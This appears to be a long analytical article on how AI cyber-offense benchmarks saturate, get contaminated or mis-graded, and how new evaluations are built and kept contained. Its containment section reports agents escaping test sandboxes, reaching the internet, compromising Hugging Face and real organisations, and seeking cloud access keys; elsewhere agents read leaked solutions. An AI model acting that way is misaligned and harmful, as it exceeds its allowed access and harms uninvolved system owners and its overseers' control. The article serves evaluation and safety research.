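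The study's results support the claim that Mythos can turn many of the patches into exploits within a day when experts have prepared its tools. They don't establish the study's broader conclusion that one person "with no specialized expertise" could turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. Specialists built the test setup, no novices took part, and the eight Firefox exploits took roughly 12 hours.

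### Can a small suite stand in for the missing tests?

These gaps may not matter much if models that do well on one cyber test also do well on the others. An evaluator could then rank models on a few dozen tasks and infer how they would do on the rest. Such a correlation is plausible. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. AISI also found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months up to February 2026, close to the 4.2 months it calculates for software tasks from the results of METR, a research nonprofit.

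Similar trends are only indirect evidence, since two abilities can improve at the same pace overall while individual models are good at one and bad at the other. Comparing the same models on two benchmarks is a better test. Five models appear in the main results of both ExploitBench and ExploitGym. From most to fewest successes on ExploitGym, they are Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.1. Ranking them by the number of ExploitBench bugs on which they gained a primitive inside the V8 sandbox gives the same order, except that Gemini and GPT-5.5 swap places.

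The rank correlation is 0.9, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relationship. Two random orders of five models would agree this well about 4% of the time. So a small suite can rank models well, at least when the other suite tests similar skills and the models range from weak to strong.

Closely matched models such as GPT-5.5 and Mythos are harder to rank, because which one scores higher depends on what the suite covers. On AISI's most difficult narrow tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos 68.6%, according to Digital Today. Epoch AI notes that skeptics used such results to argue that Mythos was nothing special. Mythos was far ahead on ExploitBench, but GPT-5.5 solved more of ExploitGym's Linux kernel tasks.

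AISI found a similar problem with an open-weight model. AISI reports that the model performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on narrow tasks, but only matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on network ranges. Someone who inferred its network skills from the narrow tasks would have overestimated them by about three months of progress.

A correct ranking can also hide what the leading model is able to do. Ranking Mythos and Opus 4.8 by Windows crashes, 18 to 15, gives the right order, but those counts don't show that Mythos would gain full control through eight of the flaws and Opus through none. Likewise, the ExploitBench scores of 100% for Astra and 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol don't show that Astra would finish every completed run of the Zero Energy range and Sol none. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that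 AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

The level a model reaches matters more than its rank when deciding whether it needs stronger safeguards. The correlation argument justifies using a small suite for routine comparisons, such as checking whether a new checkpoint has improved, but not skipping tests of the abilities the suite leaves out, especially stealth. Irregular's scores for Sol and Astra barely differed on stealth but differed by 15 points on exploitation.

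## Recognizing a saturated suite and deciding what it can still rule out

A suite is saturated when leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them or shows their limits. Even a suite that covers the right abilities then stops being useful for measuring progress. Stanford's 2026 AI Index warned that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*.

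### Signs of saturation

The clearest sign of saturation is that scores cluster near the top, though how near they must be depends on the number of tasks. Suppose one model solves 35 of 40 tasks and its successor solves all 40, with one attempt per task. If the two models were equally good, all five tasks on which they differ would still favor the same model about 6% of the time, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence of progress. A 40-task suite therefore has little room to show improvement once a model solves about 88% of it. At the same percentage, ExploitGym would still have more than 100 unsolved tasks on which a better model could improve.

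A suite can also saturate below 100% if the remaining failures come from broken tasks. Epoch AI calls such a suite "functionally saturated". In CyberGym, the crash-reproduction benchmark, Epoch AI found that about 5% of the bug descriptions were too vague, so it treats 95% as the maximum score. It suspects that the real ceiling is lower, because the instructions don't make clear that only the described bug counts. Anthropic has reported that leading models can crash the program in at least 95% of the tasks if any bug is allowed. A model that scores 83% may therefore have lost most of the other 17 points by triggering a different bug.

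A third sign of saturation is that models differ in cost or speed but hardly at all in success. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) tests whether models can find and patch security bugs. On November 5, 2026, its top eight models scored between 75.2% and 80.4%, but their costs ranged from $0.05 to $5.11 per test. The cheapest, MiMo V2.6 Flash, scored only 2.5 percentage points below the most expensive, Gemini 4 Argon. This suggests saturation but doesn't prove it, since about a fifth of the tasks remain unsolved. The suite is saturated if the models all fail the same tasks and a human expert can't solve them either. If the expert can solve them, the suite can still measure improvement, and the current models are about equally good.

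A high total can also rest on very few bugs. Anthropic turned its earlier Firefox experiment into a formal test with 50 groups of crashes and five attempts per group. According to its system card for Mythos Preview, nearly every successful attempt used the same two bugs, whichever crash the model started from. When Anthropic removed both bugs and ran the test again, Mythos still did best. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited one. The smaller model Sonnet 4.6 did better after the removal, apparently because it had been spending its time on two promising bugs that it couldn't exploit.

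### Telling saturation from contamination and flawed tasks

Contamination and flawed tasks can produce the same scores as saturation, but each calls for a different check.

| Cause | Effect on the score | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | High because models can do the tasks | Scores stay high on new tasks of the same kind and difficulty |
| Contamination | High because models have seen the answers | Scores fall on new tasks of the same kind and difficulty |
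| Impossible tasks | Stuck below 100% | The builder's own solution fails too |
| Grading errors | Too high or too low | People read a sample of runs and disagree with the grader |

The US government's testing center, CAISI, also distinguishes training-data contamination from *solution contamination*, in which an agent comes across the answer during the test, for example through a web search or in a leftover file. This can happen even with tasks written after the model's release. CAISI discovered that agents had found the solution to one Cybench puzzle in a configuration file, where someone had accidentally left it.

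Endor Labs, the security company that tests agents on repairing code, had a similar problem in June 2026. Compagna (2026), in *Recall, not reasoning*, reports that newly released models, especially Opus 4.8, at first seemed to do very well. A closer review found that some scores were too high because agents had read leaked files or recalled the original developers' patches. The first scores alone would have made the suite seem to be nearing saturation.

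The opposite mistake is to overlook saturation because the harness is weak. *CORE-Bench Hard* is a benchmark outside cybersecurity. Its maintainers declared it solved after someone ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. The model did far better there than in the harness they had been using, especially after they corrected a few grading errors by hand.

### How Cybench filled up

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) built *Cybench* from 40 puzzles that had taken the fastest human teams between 2 minutes and almost 25 hours to solve. They wrote a solution for every puzzle to make sure it was solvable, and intended the benchmark to stay relevant for years. Without hints, none of the eight models they tested solved a puzzle that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

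The table follows Cybench from that point on. The leaderboard scores come from a copy on the website TakeoverBench. The other columns come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 and its later card for Mythos Preview. *Cybench*, by hugobowne, transcribes the chart from the Mythos Preview card.

| Model | Released | Public leaderboard | Opus 4.6 card (37 puzzles) | Mythos card (35 puzzles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
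| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 10% | – | – |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 55% | 60% | – |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | – | 79% | 89% |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 93% | 100% |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – | – | 100% |

Anthropic's percentages are success rates per attempt. In the Mythos card, Mythos made 10 attempts at each puzzle and the other models made 30. The extra attempts make those models' averages more precise but don't raise their expected scores. In February, Opus 4.6 had already solved each of the 37 puzzles at least once in 30 attempts.

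Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* gives a widely used summary of this history, a rise from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. The 10% matches Claude 3 Opus, but the date is that of the model's release, since Cybench did not come out until August 2024. The 82% is harder to confirm. It probably belongs to Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November, but Anthropic's system cards give that model 79% and 89%. Irregular notes that it took scores from system cards that used only some of the puzzles, and that some older scores had been lowered because of contamination.

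Opus 4.5 gained ten points between the two cards, though the model hadn't changed. Anthropic explains that its grader had marked some correct answers as wrong. Anthropic also used two fewer puzzles the second time, but that can't account for all of Opus 4.6's rise from 93% to 100%. If the 35 puzzles were all among the original 37, the two dropped puzzles could have lowered its earlier score by at most about 5 points, because it had solved each of them at least once in 30 attempts. At least some of its remaining failures in February were therefore probably grading errors, which a reader of the first card would have mistaken for limits of the model.

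Better tools and larger budgets also contributed to the rise. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* reports that the original harness limited an agent to 15 steps and kept only the last three exchanges in memory. Even early models got different scores from different testers. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 10% on the original leaderboard and 20% on Princeton's *Cybench Leaderboard*. The climb from 10% to 100% therefore doesn't measure model improvement alone.

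Memorization may also have raised Cybench scores. In 2024, nearly half of the puzzles were newer than the training data of all but one of the tested models. Every puzzle is now more than two years old, and many solutions are public. But Irregular saw a similar rise on puzzles it keeps private. On the hardest group of these, the success rate was near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late fall. Those averages cover different models and harnesses, but they are good evidence that much of the progress on Cybench was real.

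Anthropic called Cybench saturated in February 2026. In April it wrote that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about leading models, and that it was considering whether to report results on such puzzles at all. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both had perfect scores on Cybench, although Mythos was far better at exploiting Firefox bugs. The perfect score is also not very precise, because Mythos's 350 attempts, all successful, covered only 35 puzzles. It could still fail on up to about 8% of similar ones.

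Anthropic decided to rely more on CyberGym and attacks against real software, but it replaced CyberGym with ExploitGym after only a few months.

### Why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked alike

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it described the model as a leap in cyber ability and gave access only to selected organizations. Skeptics answered that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many cyber benchmarks, and that releasing GPT-5.5 had caused no catastrophe.

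Epoch AI traces part of the disagreement to a mix-up between versions. Some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5. Skeptics cited those results, which were accurate for that checkpoint, but the version Anthropic released to its partners in April was much stronger.

The other cause was saturation. On CyberGym, for example, LLM Stats lists 83.1% for Mythos and 81.8% for GPT-5.5. The difference is about 20 of 1,507 tasks, which could easily be luck.

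To compare the models on a wider range of tests, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview is about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 is about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Much of Mythos's lead comes from benchmarks that were not yet saturated, including ExploitBench, ExploitGym and AISI's network ranges.

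The two intervals overlap, so the index alone is only moderate evidence that Mythos was better. Mythos's lead on ExploitGym, where both models attempted the same tasks, is stronger evidence. Together they support Epoch AI's conclusion that Mythos was clearly better at developing exploits, though the size of its lead depends on the test.

It is still unclear whether Mythos was also much better at *finding* vulnerabilities, because Epoch AI knows of no unsaturated benchmark for finding them in source code. Epoch AI instead looked at 21 organizations that had used Mythos to secure their software. Their count of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring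 data, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The program's lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos found more than earlier tools had. Only a hard test of discovery with a fixed budget would settle whether Mythos is much better at it.

### How long the replacements lasted

Cheng and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, say that when the company released Mythos Preview in April 2026, no public exploit benchmark was difficult enough to measure what it could do. ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared within weeks. Mythos scored 69% on ExploitBench's leaderboard and 17% on ExploitGym, which left plenty of room for improvement on both.

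By September, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. The benchmark had reached its ceiling in about four months, while Anthropic judged Cybench saturated 18 months after its publication. If Astra memorized some of the exploits, ExploitBench is contaminated as well as saturated.

Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, where the highest achievable score is probably well below 100%. Wang and colleagues estimated, in private correspondence with Epoch AI, that 60% to 70% of the bugs allow code execution when the defenses are off. If so, Astra has already solved 61% to 71% of the solvable tasks. Turning the defenses back on would make the benchmark harder but would also make more of the tasks impossible.

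Anthropic's SCONE-bench, which tests attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency), reached its limit even sooner. In a version with 12 recent cases, Mythos exploited each one within eight attempts. The only result that can still rise is the amount of simulated money stolen, which was $35 million for Mythos.

Other suites were not yet saturated. In June 2026, Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of the runs on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of complete attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. The two Mythos models would presumably have tied at 100% on Cybench.

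David Slater, a co-founder of the AI attack-testing company Armadin, told Axios that his company already considered public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless" by late 2025. Armadin's agents had beaten all of them within four weeks, but they had additional training and help from human experts. Without that help, Opus 4.6 still failed at least a quarter of CyberGym's tasks in February 2026. Armadin sells the kind of realistic testing Slater recommends, but he is right that performance on short puzzles is weak evidence of how well a model can attack real systems.

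### What a score can rule out

A developer with a safety framework often wants to rule out an ability, which means showing that a model is very unlikely to have it. A score helps only if models with the ability would score differently from models without it.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model can build exploits for well-defended software. She gives it a hard suite on which a capable model would do badly 5% of the time and an incapable one 90% of the time. If the model does badly, the chance that it has the ability falls to about 2%:

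(0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 0.02

With a poor harness, a capable model might score low half the time. The same low score would then leave a 19% chance that the model has the ability, so a hard suite also needs good elicitation.

Now suppose she uses an easy suite, on which 99% of capable models and 95% of incapable ones get a perfect score. If the model gets a perfect score, her estimate moves only from 30% to 31%. The result doesn't suggest that the model is dangerous, but it can't reassure her either. (All of these percentages are illustrative.)

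A low score also rules out an ability only if that ability depends on the tasks the model failed. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 argues that real systems are harder to break into than its puzzles about exploiting programs on a remote server, so a model that can't solve the puzzles is unlikely to manage a real operation. Failing a very hard test rules out less. GPT-5.5, for example, failed at browser exploits but still took over AISI's simulated company network.

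Anthropic states this logic most explicitly for a different risk, the automation of its own research. It decided that a score below 0.6 on a set of research tasks would rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for that ability, and that a higher score would call for closer scrutiny. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604, and Anthropic concluded only that the test could no longer rule this out. It also surveyed 18 staff members who had worked with the model, and none thought it had crossed the threshold. The survey is weaker evidence than a hard test that the model fails, because it depends on the opinions of the company's own employees.

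Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with added safeguards, including faster detection of misuse. Its policy had no formal threshold for cyber abilities at the time. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card, Zvi complains that the model had saturated the cyber tests "but they say it's fine". He is right that a saturated test can't support a reassuring conclusion, but Anthropic had other evidence. Opus 4.6 had failed many of the hardest tasks in the company's own expert-led testing and had rarely managed to exploit the Firefox bugs.

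The other evidence on Mythos Preview pointed the opposite way. The model found zero-days in real software and turned many of them into exploits. Anthropic also reports that engineers with no formal security training asked it to find serious vulnerabilities overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. This is an anecdote, but we learn more about risk from it than we would from another perfect score on puzzles. Anthropic restricted access to the model.

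### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

The Frontier Model Forum describes two cyber thresholds in OpenAI's framework. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating complete operations against reasonably hardened targets. It is "Critical" if it can build zero-day exploits for many hardened systems or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets by itself.

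On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. On September 1, it announced that the model met the threshold. The two claims need different evidence. A developer can't rule out an ability when it has no hard test that the model fails, but to conclude that the model has the ability, it needs successes that match the definition.

Astra's 100% on ExploitBench mainly means that nobody can rule out the Critical level by pointing to failures on that benchmark. The score can't establish that Astra has reached that level, because ExploitBench, like ExploitGym, starts from known bugs.

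The two zero-days that Astra found and used while attempting OpenAI's private set of V8 bugs are much closer to the definition. They show that the model can find and exploit zero-days in at least one heavily defended program, but OpenAI's framework requires this for "many" systems. The expert-led assessments also covered a hardened operating system and are the best match for the threshold.

Irregular's tests also provided evidence on the other side, as they included no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets. But "hardened" has no fixed meaning, and OpenAI still had to judge how hardened systems must be and how many count as "many".

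Classifying the model as Critical was reasonable given that uncertainty. If OpenAI was wrong, the result was mainly a delay and some unnecessary restrictions. If it had made the opposite mistake, it could have given the public a tool for producing zero-day exploits. But developers can't keep reasoning this way without harder tests. If every new model saturates the tests and no developer can rule anything out, the threshold no longer separates dangerous models from ordinary ones.

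### Why keep a saturated suite

Cybench is still useful for catching regressions. If a model that should solve nearly everything suddenly scores 60%, something has probably gone wrong with the model, the harness or the safeguards. Claude Fable 5 scored 0% in the tests by Kassianik and colleagues, clearly because of refusals rather than inability. On a very hard suite, a zero would not have been surprising, so an evaluator might have missed the refusals.

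A tighter budget can also restore some of the spread between models' scores. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were 18 points apart in Kassianik and colleagues' test, which capped spending at $2.10 per run. A capped test like this compares how efficiently the models solve easy tasks, but it can't show which is better at hard ones.

Another option is to report easy and hard tasks separately. AISI groups its hacking puzzles into levels from "technical non-expert" to "expert", so a perfect score on the easy ones doesn't hide failures on the rest.

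Old suites are also good for comparing small and open models. Princeton's leaderboard for 2025 lists 25% for o3-mini, 7.5% for GPT-4o mini and 0% for the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-4o mini's run cost $0.48. A suite too easy for the best models can show when a cheap model, or one anyone can download and run without safeguards, catches up with last year's leaders. In Kassianik and colleagues' test, for instance, the cheap DeepSeek v4 Flash outscored Opus 4.8.

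Another reason Anthropic gives for running Cybench is that other developers use it too. Shared tests also let researchers place models from different years on one scale, as Epoch AI does with its index. Without the older suites, few tests would have been run on both 2024 and 2026 models.

For small models, a low score on Cybench is more trustworthy than a high one. A model that fails easy puzzles in a good harness, without refusing, is very unlikely to carry out a difficult attack. A high score may come partly from published solutions, so an evaluator should test the model on new puzzles of similar difficulty before concluding that it has caught up.

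## Building new security evaluations and why it is slow

Builders now have to replace exploit benchmarks almost as fast as they can make them. ExploitBench reached its ceiling about four months after publication, while Irregular spent six months building its newest benchmark, FrontierCyber, before announcing it. Scripts can do much of the work of building a benchmark, but several steps need people who can break into well-defended software.

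| Step | What software can do | What still needs experts |
|---|---|---|
| Find hard targets | Collect new patches and bug reports | Judge which flaws an attacker could use |
| Reproduce them | Fetch and build old versions | Repair failed builds and set up unusual conditions |
| Prove them solvable | Rerun an existing exploit | Write the first exploit |
| Write the grader | Apply the same checks to every attempt | Choose the proof of success and try to cheat it |
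| Calibrate difficulty | Calculate solve rates | Predict the difficulty of tasks no model has solved |
| Run it safely | Reset machines and block connections | Look for ways out and investigate alarms |
| Keep it secret | Change flags and search for leaks | Decide whom to trust with the tasks |
| Maintain it | Rebuild every task on a schedule | Replace tasks that have become public or too easy |

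### From a bug to a working task

Reproducing a known bug is the easiest step to automate, at least for a program with orderly public records. Lee and Brumley wrote a script that takes the number of a V8 bug, looks up the vulnerable version and the patch, and writes the build instructions. The build compiles V8 in five configurations. Each environment is about 80 GB uncompressed, so storing all 41 separately takes about 3.3 TB.

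This doesn't work for every bug. Wang and colleagues dropped more than half of their V8 candidates for ExploitGym because they couldn't reproduce them.

Proving that a task is solvable takes more skill. Each web exploit in CVE-Bench took its builders 5 to 24 person-hours. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* estimates that an experienced practitioner would need several days to build one of the database exploits that the model built. If every exploit took three working days, a suite of 41 would occupy one expert for about six months.

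A strong model can help confirm that tasks are solvable by solving them legitimately. But this only works for tasks that models can already do. For harder tasks, the builder needs to either use a human expert or, like Wang and colleagues, include tasks that may be impossible.

ExploitBench's grader is a large program. Its checks for primitives and code execution take about 1,000 lines of code inside V8, where an agent can't disable them by replacing a file, and a separate server adds about 2,600 lines. Grading one submission requires starting V8 twelve times. The grader returns only the list of flags earned, so an agent learns little about the checks by submitting repeatedly.

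Builders also have to check whether the grader can be cheated before they run agents on it. Lee and Brumley found two ways to cheat their early prototypes. They can reuse the finished grader for every later V8 bug, but a test on phones or the Linux kernel would need a new one. Adding a 42nd V8 task therefore takes much less work than adding the first task on a new kind of target, which gives builders a reason to add more tasks on the same target instead of covering new ones.

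Running the models costs money too. Mythos Preview averaged $203.93 per run in ExploitBench's primary arm, so three runs on each of 41 bugs cost about $25,000. Based on the average costs Lee and Brumley report, all 2,337 runs of the nine models in their three arms cost about $108,000.

### The price of an unknown flaw

All these tasks start from a published flaw. To test discovery and still have an answer key, a builder needs a flaw that she knows about but whose details are unavailable to the model.

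Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that a client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, based on serious unpublished vulnerabilities, or zero-days. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, looked into buying some. He said that a single zero-day can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a suite the size of ExploitBench would cost $2 million to $4 million, not including the cost of running models on it.

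That range is one evaluator's estimate, and prices presumably vary with the target. But the purchase would be hard to justify even at a lower price. If the evaluator keeps the flaw secret, the software's users remain exposed. If she reports it, the maker will patch it and it will no longer be a zero-day.

One AI company told Canal that its model could use the open internet as an "exploit finder". This would save him the purchase price, but it is a terrible way to test models because they would probe systems whose owners never agreed to it, and no two models would face the same targets.

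### FrontierCyber sets a goal without a known route

Irregular avoids the need for a known solution by using real systems in a laboratory. *FrontierCyber* describes challenges on current phones, routers, databases and other systems in which nobody has planted a flaw. Each challenge has a fixed objective, such as getting an app with no special permissions to read a private file. Every model starts with the same access, tools and budget, but has to work out for itself how to reach the objective.

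Irregular verifies success by hiding a flag that the model can reach only by achieving the objective. It also places markers that reveal partial progress. For example, a browser shouldn't be able to find out which apps are on a phone, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably found a leak, even if it never completes the attack.

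Experts review the partial results with help from an AI grader, which Irregular checks against the experts' judgments. Partial scores therefore depend more on human opinion than ExploitBench's do, but full successes don't, because the agent still has to produce the evidence.

Before testing any model, Irregular predicts how hard each challenge will be. It considers features such as how complex the code is, how closely people have already examined it and how strong its defenses are, then assigns the challenge to one of four difficulty bands. After the tests, it compares its predictions with the models' results.

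Irregular plans to publish a fuller report on the challenges, scoring and results. Its assessment of GPT-6 Astra gives the most detailed results so far.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

If the challenges are independent, Astra's lead is too large to be luck. Even if the two models solved none of the same challenges, which is the least favorable case for Astra, McNemar's test would give 52²/120 = 22.5, far above the usual cutoff of 3.84. But the challenges may not be independent, because a model might use one flaw in a phone to solve several of them.

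The difficulty predictions were less accurate. Sol solved about the same share of Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Chance may explain some of this, but it's difficult to tell how much because Irregular doesn't say how many challenges each band contains. Until Irregular publishes recalibrated bands, a model's score on "Hard" challenges is weak evidence of the level of difficulty it can handle.

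The zeros in the Elite band are also weak evidence that models can't solve those challenges. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, Sol's 34 successes imply at least 195 challenges in the three lower bands, which leaves at most 31 in Elite. A model could fail 31 challenges in a row and still have a true success rate of 9%. Nobody has shown that the Elite systems contain a usable flaw, so some of those challenges may be impossible.

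Astra found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database and one in the JavaScript engine of a common browser. For the browser challenge, Irregular had turned off the content sandbox, so an attacker would need a further exploit against an ordinary installation. Astra did not find 86 zero-days, because some challenges use old software versions with known flaws. The published totals don't separate these from the challenges that require discovery.

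### A test that changes while it runs

Real systems keep changing, so Irregular ties each result to a *snapshot*, a fixed version of the challenges, software and scoring rules. In its earlier assessment, Irregular reported that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%), compared with 15% in the table above. The number of challenges changed between the two assessments, so the increase doesn't mean that Sol improved.

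Irregular also warns against comparing runs from different dates, even on the same snapshot, because public knowledge of the flaws changes. In one test, Irregular told Sol to run code outside a sandbox. Sol noticed that the sandbox's developers had merged a fix for a possible security flaw 55 minutes before the test began. The installed version still had the flaw, and Sol captured the flag about four hours in. A model tested an hour earlier wouldn't have had that clue. Irregular compared Astra and Sol on the same snapshot, but its post doesn't give the dates of the runs.

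Finding a new vulnerability also creates work that testing on known bugs does not. Irregular reports new vulnerabilities to the affected companies and publishes only general descriptions while people may still be using vulnerable versions. Until the patch is out, the records of the run are dangerous and need protection. Once the flaw is public, the same challenge tests only whether a model can exploit an N-day, so each success leaves fewer challenges that test discovery.

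Evaluators need a plan for disclosure even if they aren't trying to find zero-days. In December 2025, Irregular reported that its evaluation system had unexpectedly found three zero-days while it was adding more realistic systems to an older suite. The developers have since patched them.

### Containment is part of the cost

A model that can break into a browser may also be able to escape its test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a restricted test environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face while trying to complete a benchmark. According to The Space Lab's *Trump's White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google* (2026), the agents exploited several vulnerabilities, including one previously unknown. METR investigated the attack and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

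Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cyber evaluation runs. It found three cases in which Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of real organizations. The models had been solving capture-the-flag puzzles in misconfigured environments.

Three cases in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, but this average is misleading. A single setup mistake exposes every run in that environment, while agents may never escape an environment that is correctly isolated. Evaluators therefore learn more from checking each environment than from counting runs without an incident.

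These failures also cause delays, because evaluators cannot run even a finished benchmark while testing is halted. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post from August 31, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. AISI had also paused its riskiest cyber tests.

Allowing only the connections that a task requires is a reasonable compromise between isolation and realistic tools. *SoK* (2026) reports that in the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defense research agency DARPA, each competing system worked in its own isolated network and could reach only the competition's interface, the files it needed to build software, and the language models.

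Even the sandbox needs constant checking. David Slater of Armadin told Axios that agents try to escape into the cloud systems that host them, using any access keys they can find. Keeping the sandbox up to date may not be enough. The fix that gave Sol its clue didn't appear in a release until four days later, so an evaluator who installed every update promptly would still have been vulnerable.

US agencies have since published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that these include watching for unexpected activity and confirming containment before agents resume work. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies have promised the White House to announce a process by December 31, 2026 for controls to stop models from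 reaching systems in unexpected ways. Both measures are sensible, but someone still has to build and test the controls for each new environment.

### Private and classified tests

Keeping tasks private delays contamination, but outsiders then can't check the tasks for errors. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that the US standards agency NIST is trying this on a public platform, which will grade models in selected areas on data that only NIST holds.

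An evaluator testing a closed model usually can't keep the task fully secret, because she has to send it to the developer's servers. She then depends on the developer not to keep it or train on it. She could ask to run the model on her own machines, but developers have strong reasons to refuse.

Keeping a test private also doesn't stop it from becoming too easy. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* announced a private set of multi-stage attacks, and at the time no model Irregular had tested could solve any of them. This was apparently the suite it later named CyScenarioBench. By September 2026, Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts on CyScenarioBench and had solved 9 of 10 scenarios at least once.

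President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave US agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly doesn't create a licensing requirement.

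A classified test has advantages. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, acknowledges that secrecy prevents adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. The NSA also has its own experts and presumably knows of vulnerabilities that a private evaluator would have to buy.

Hickok objects that the order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress, and that some developers may not learn how the government judged their own models. Mistakes found in public benchmarks strengthen her objection. Outsiders discovered that over a third of XBOW's public tasks no longer built, and Anthropic found that its Cybench grader had been rejecting correct answers. Classified tests will have mistakes too, and far fewer people will be able to notice them.

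By the August 1 deadline, the government had finished at least the voluntary part. An official said the framework was complete and talks on the next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). But the White House wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

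At least one developer has used the White House's testing framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra for review and found the process "productive". Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but didn't name the participating companies.

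The process may be a good way to warn the government about a dangerous model. But it doesn't replace the public test suites that have become too easy for models, because nobody outside the process can say what Astra scored or how hard the tasks were.

### What automation and shared tools can speed up

Inspect Cyber, a free software package from AISI, reduces the setup code that evaluators have to write. They describe the machines, the instructions and the flag in standard configuration files, which makes tests easier to share and repeat. They can run the same task with different agents, create variants with more or fewer hints, and run their own solution to check that the task still works. Evaluators still have to find a hard target, write the exploit that proves the task solvable and decide what should count as success.

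The most promising way to generate more tasks automatically is to connect a finished grader to a steady supply of new bugs. ExploitBench's script and grader could turn each suitable V8 patch into a task soon after its release, before most models have had a chance to train on it. Astra did much worse on OpenAI's private set of recent V8 bugs than on ExploitBench, which shows how useful new tasks can be. However, a script can't determine whether a new bug is exploitable.

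Builders can also copy known flaws into other programs. The directory Cyber LLM Benchmark Hub (2026) lists ZeroDayBench, for which Lau, Sloot, Raj and colleagues did this with 22 critical vulnerabilities, using open-source programs. This gives the builders a known answer that a model can't simply recall. But the model may recognize the pattern from the original bug, and an inserted flaw may be easier to find than one that survived years of inspection.

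Models can also help write tasks, as Claude Opus 4.6 did for part of ExploitGym. This saves expert time, but even a suite of thousands of these tasks could fail to test what the next model will be able to do.

### Is design really the bottleneck?

Evaluators complain about the cost of computing, limited access to models, and testing periods that have sometimes shrunk from weeks to days, according to Axios. Many evaluators think the main problem is that nobody can design good enough tests. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios there is "a crisis in benchmarking", and Cisco built its own test because it couldn't find a suitable one.

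Computing costs limit how thoroughly models can be tested. Running GPT-5.5 once through ExploitGym's 898 tasks cost about $31,000, and Wang and colleagues left the model out of their six-hour test because of the expense. Long attacks on real systems will cost more. But a larger computing budget would not have made ExploitBench useful again after Astra scored 100% on it.

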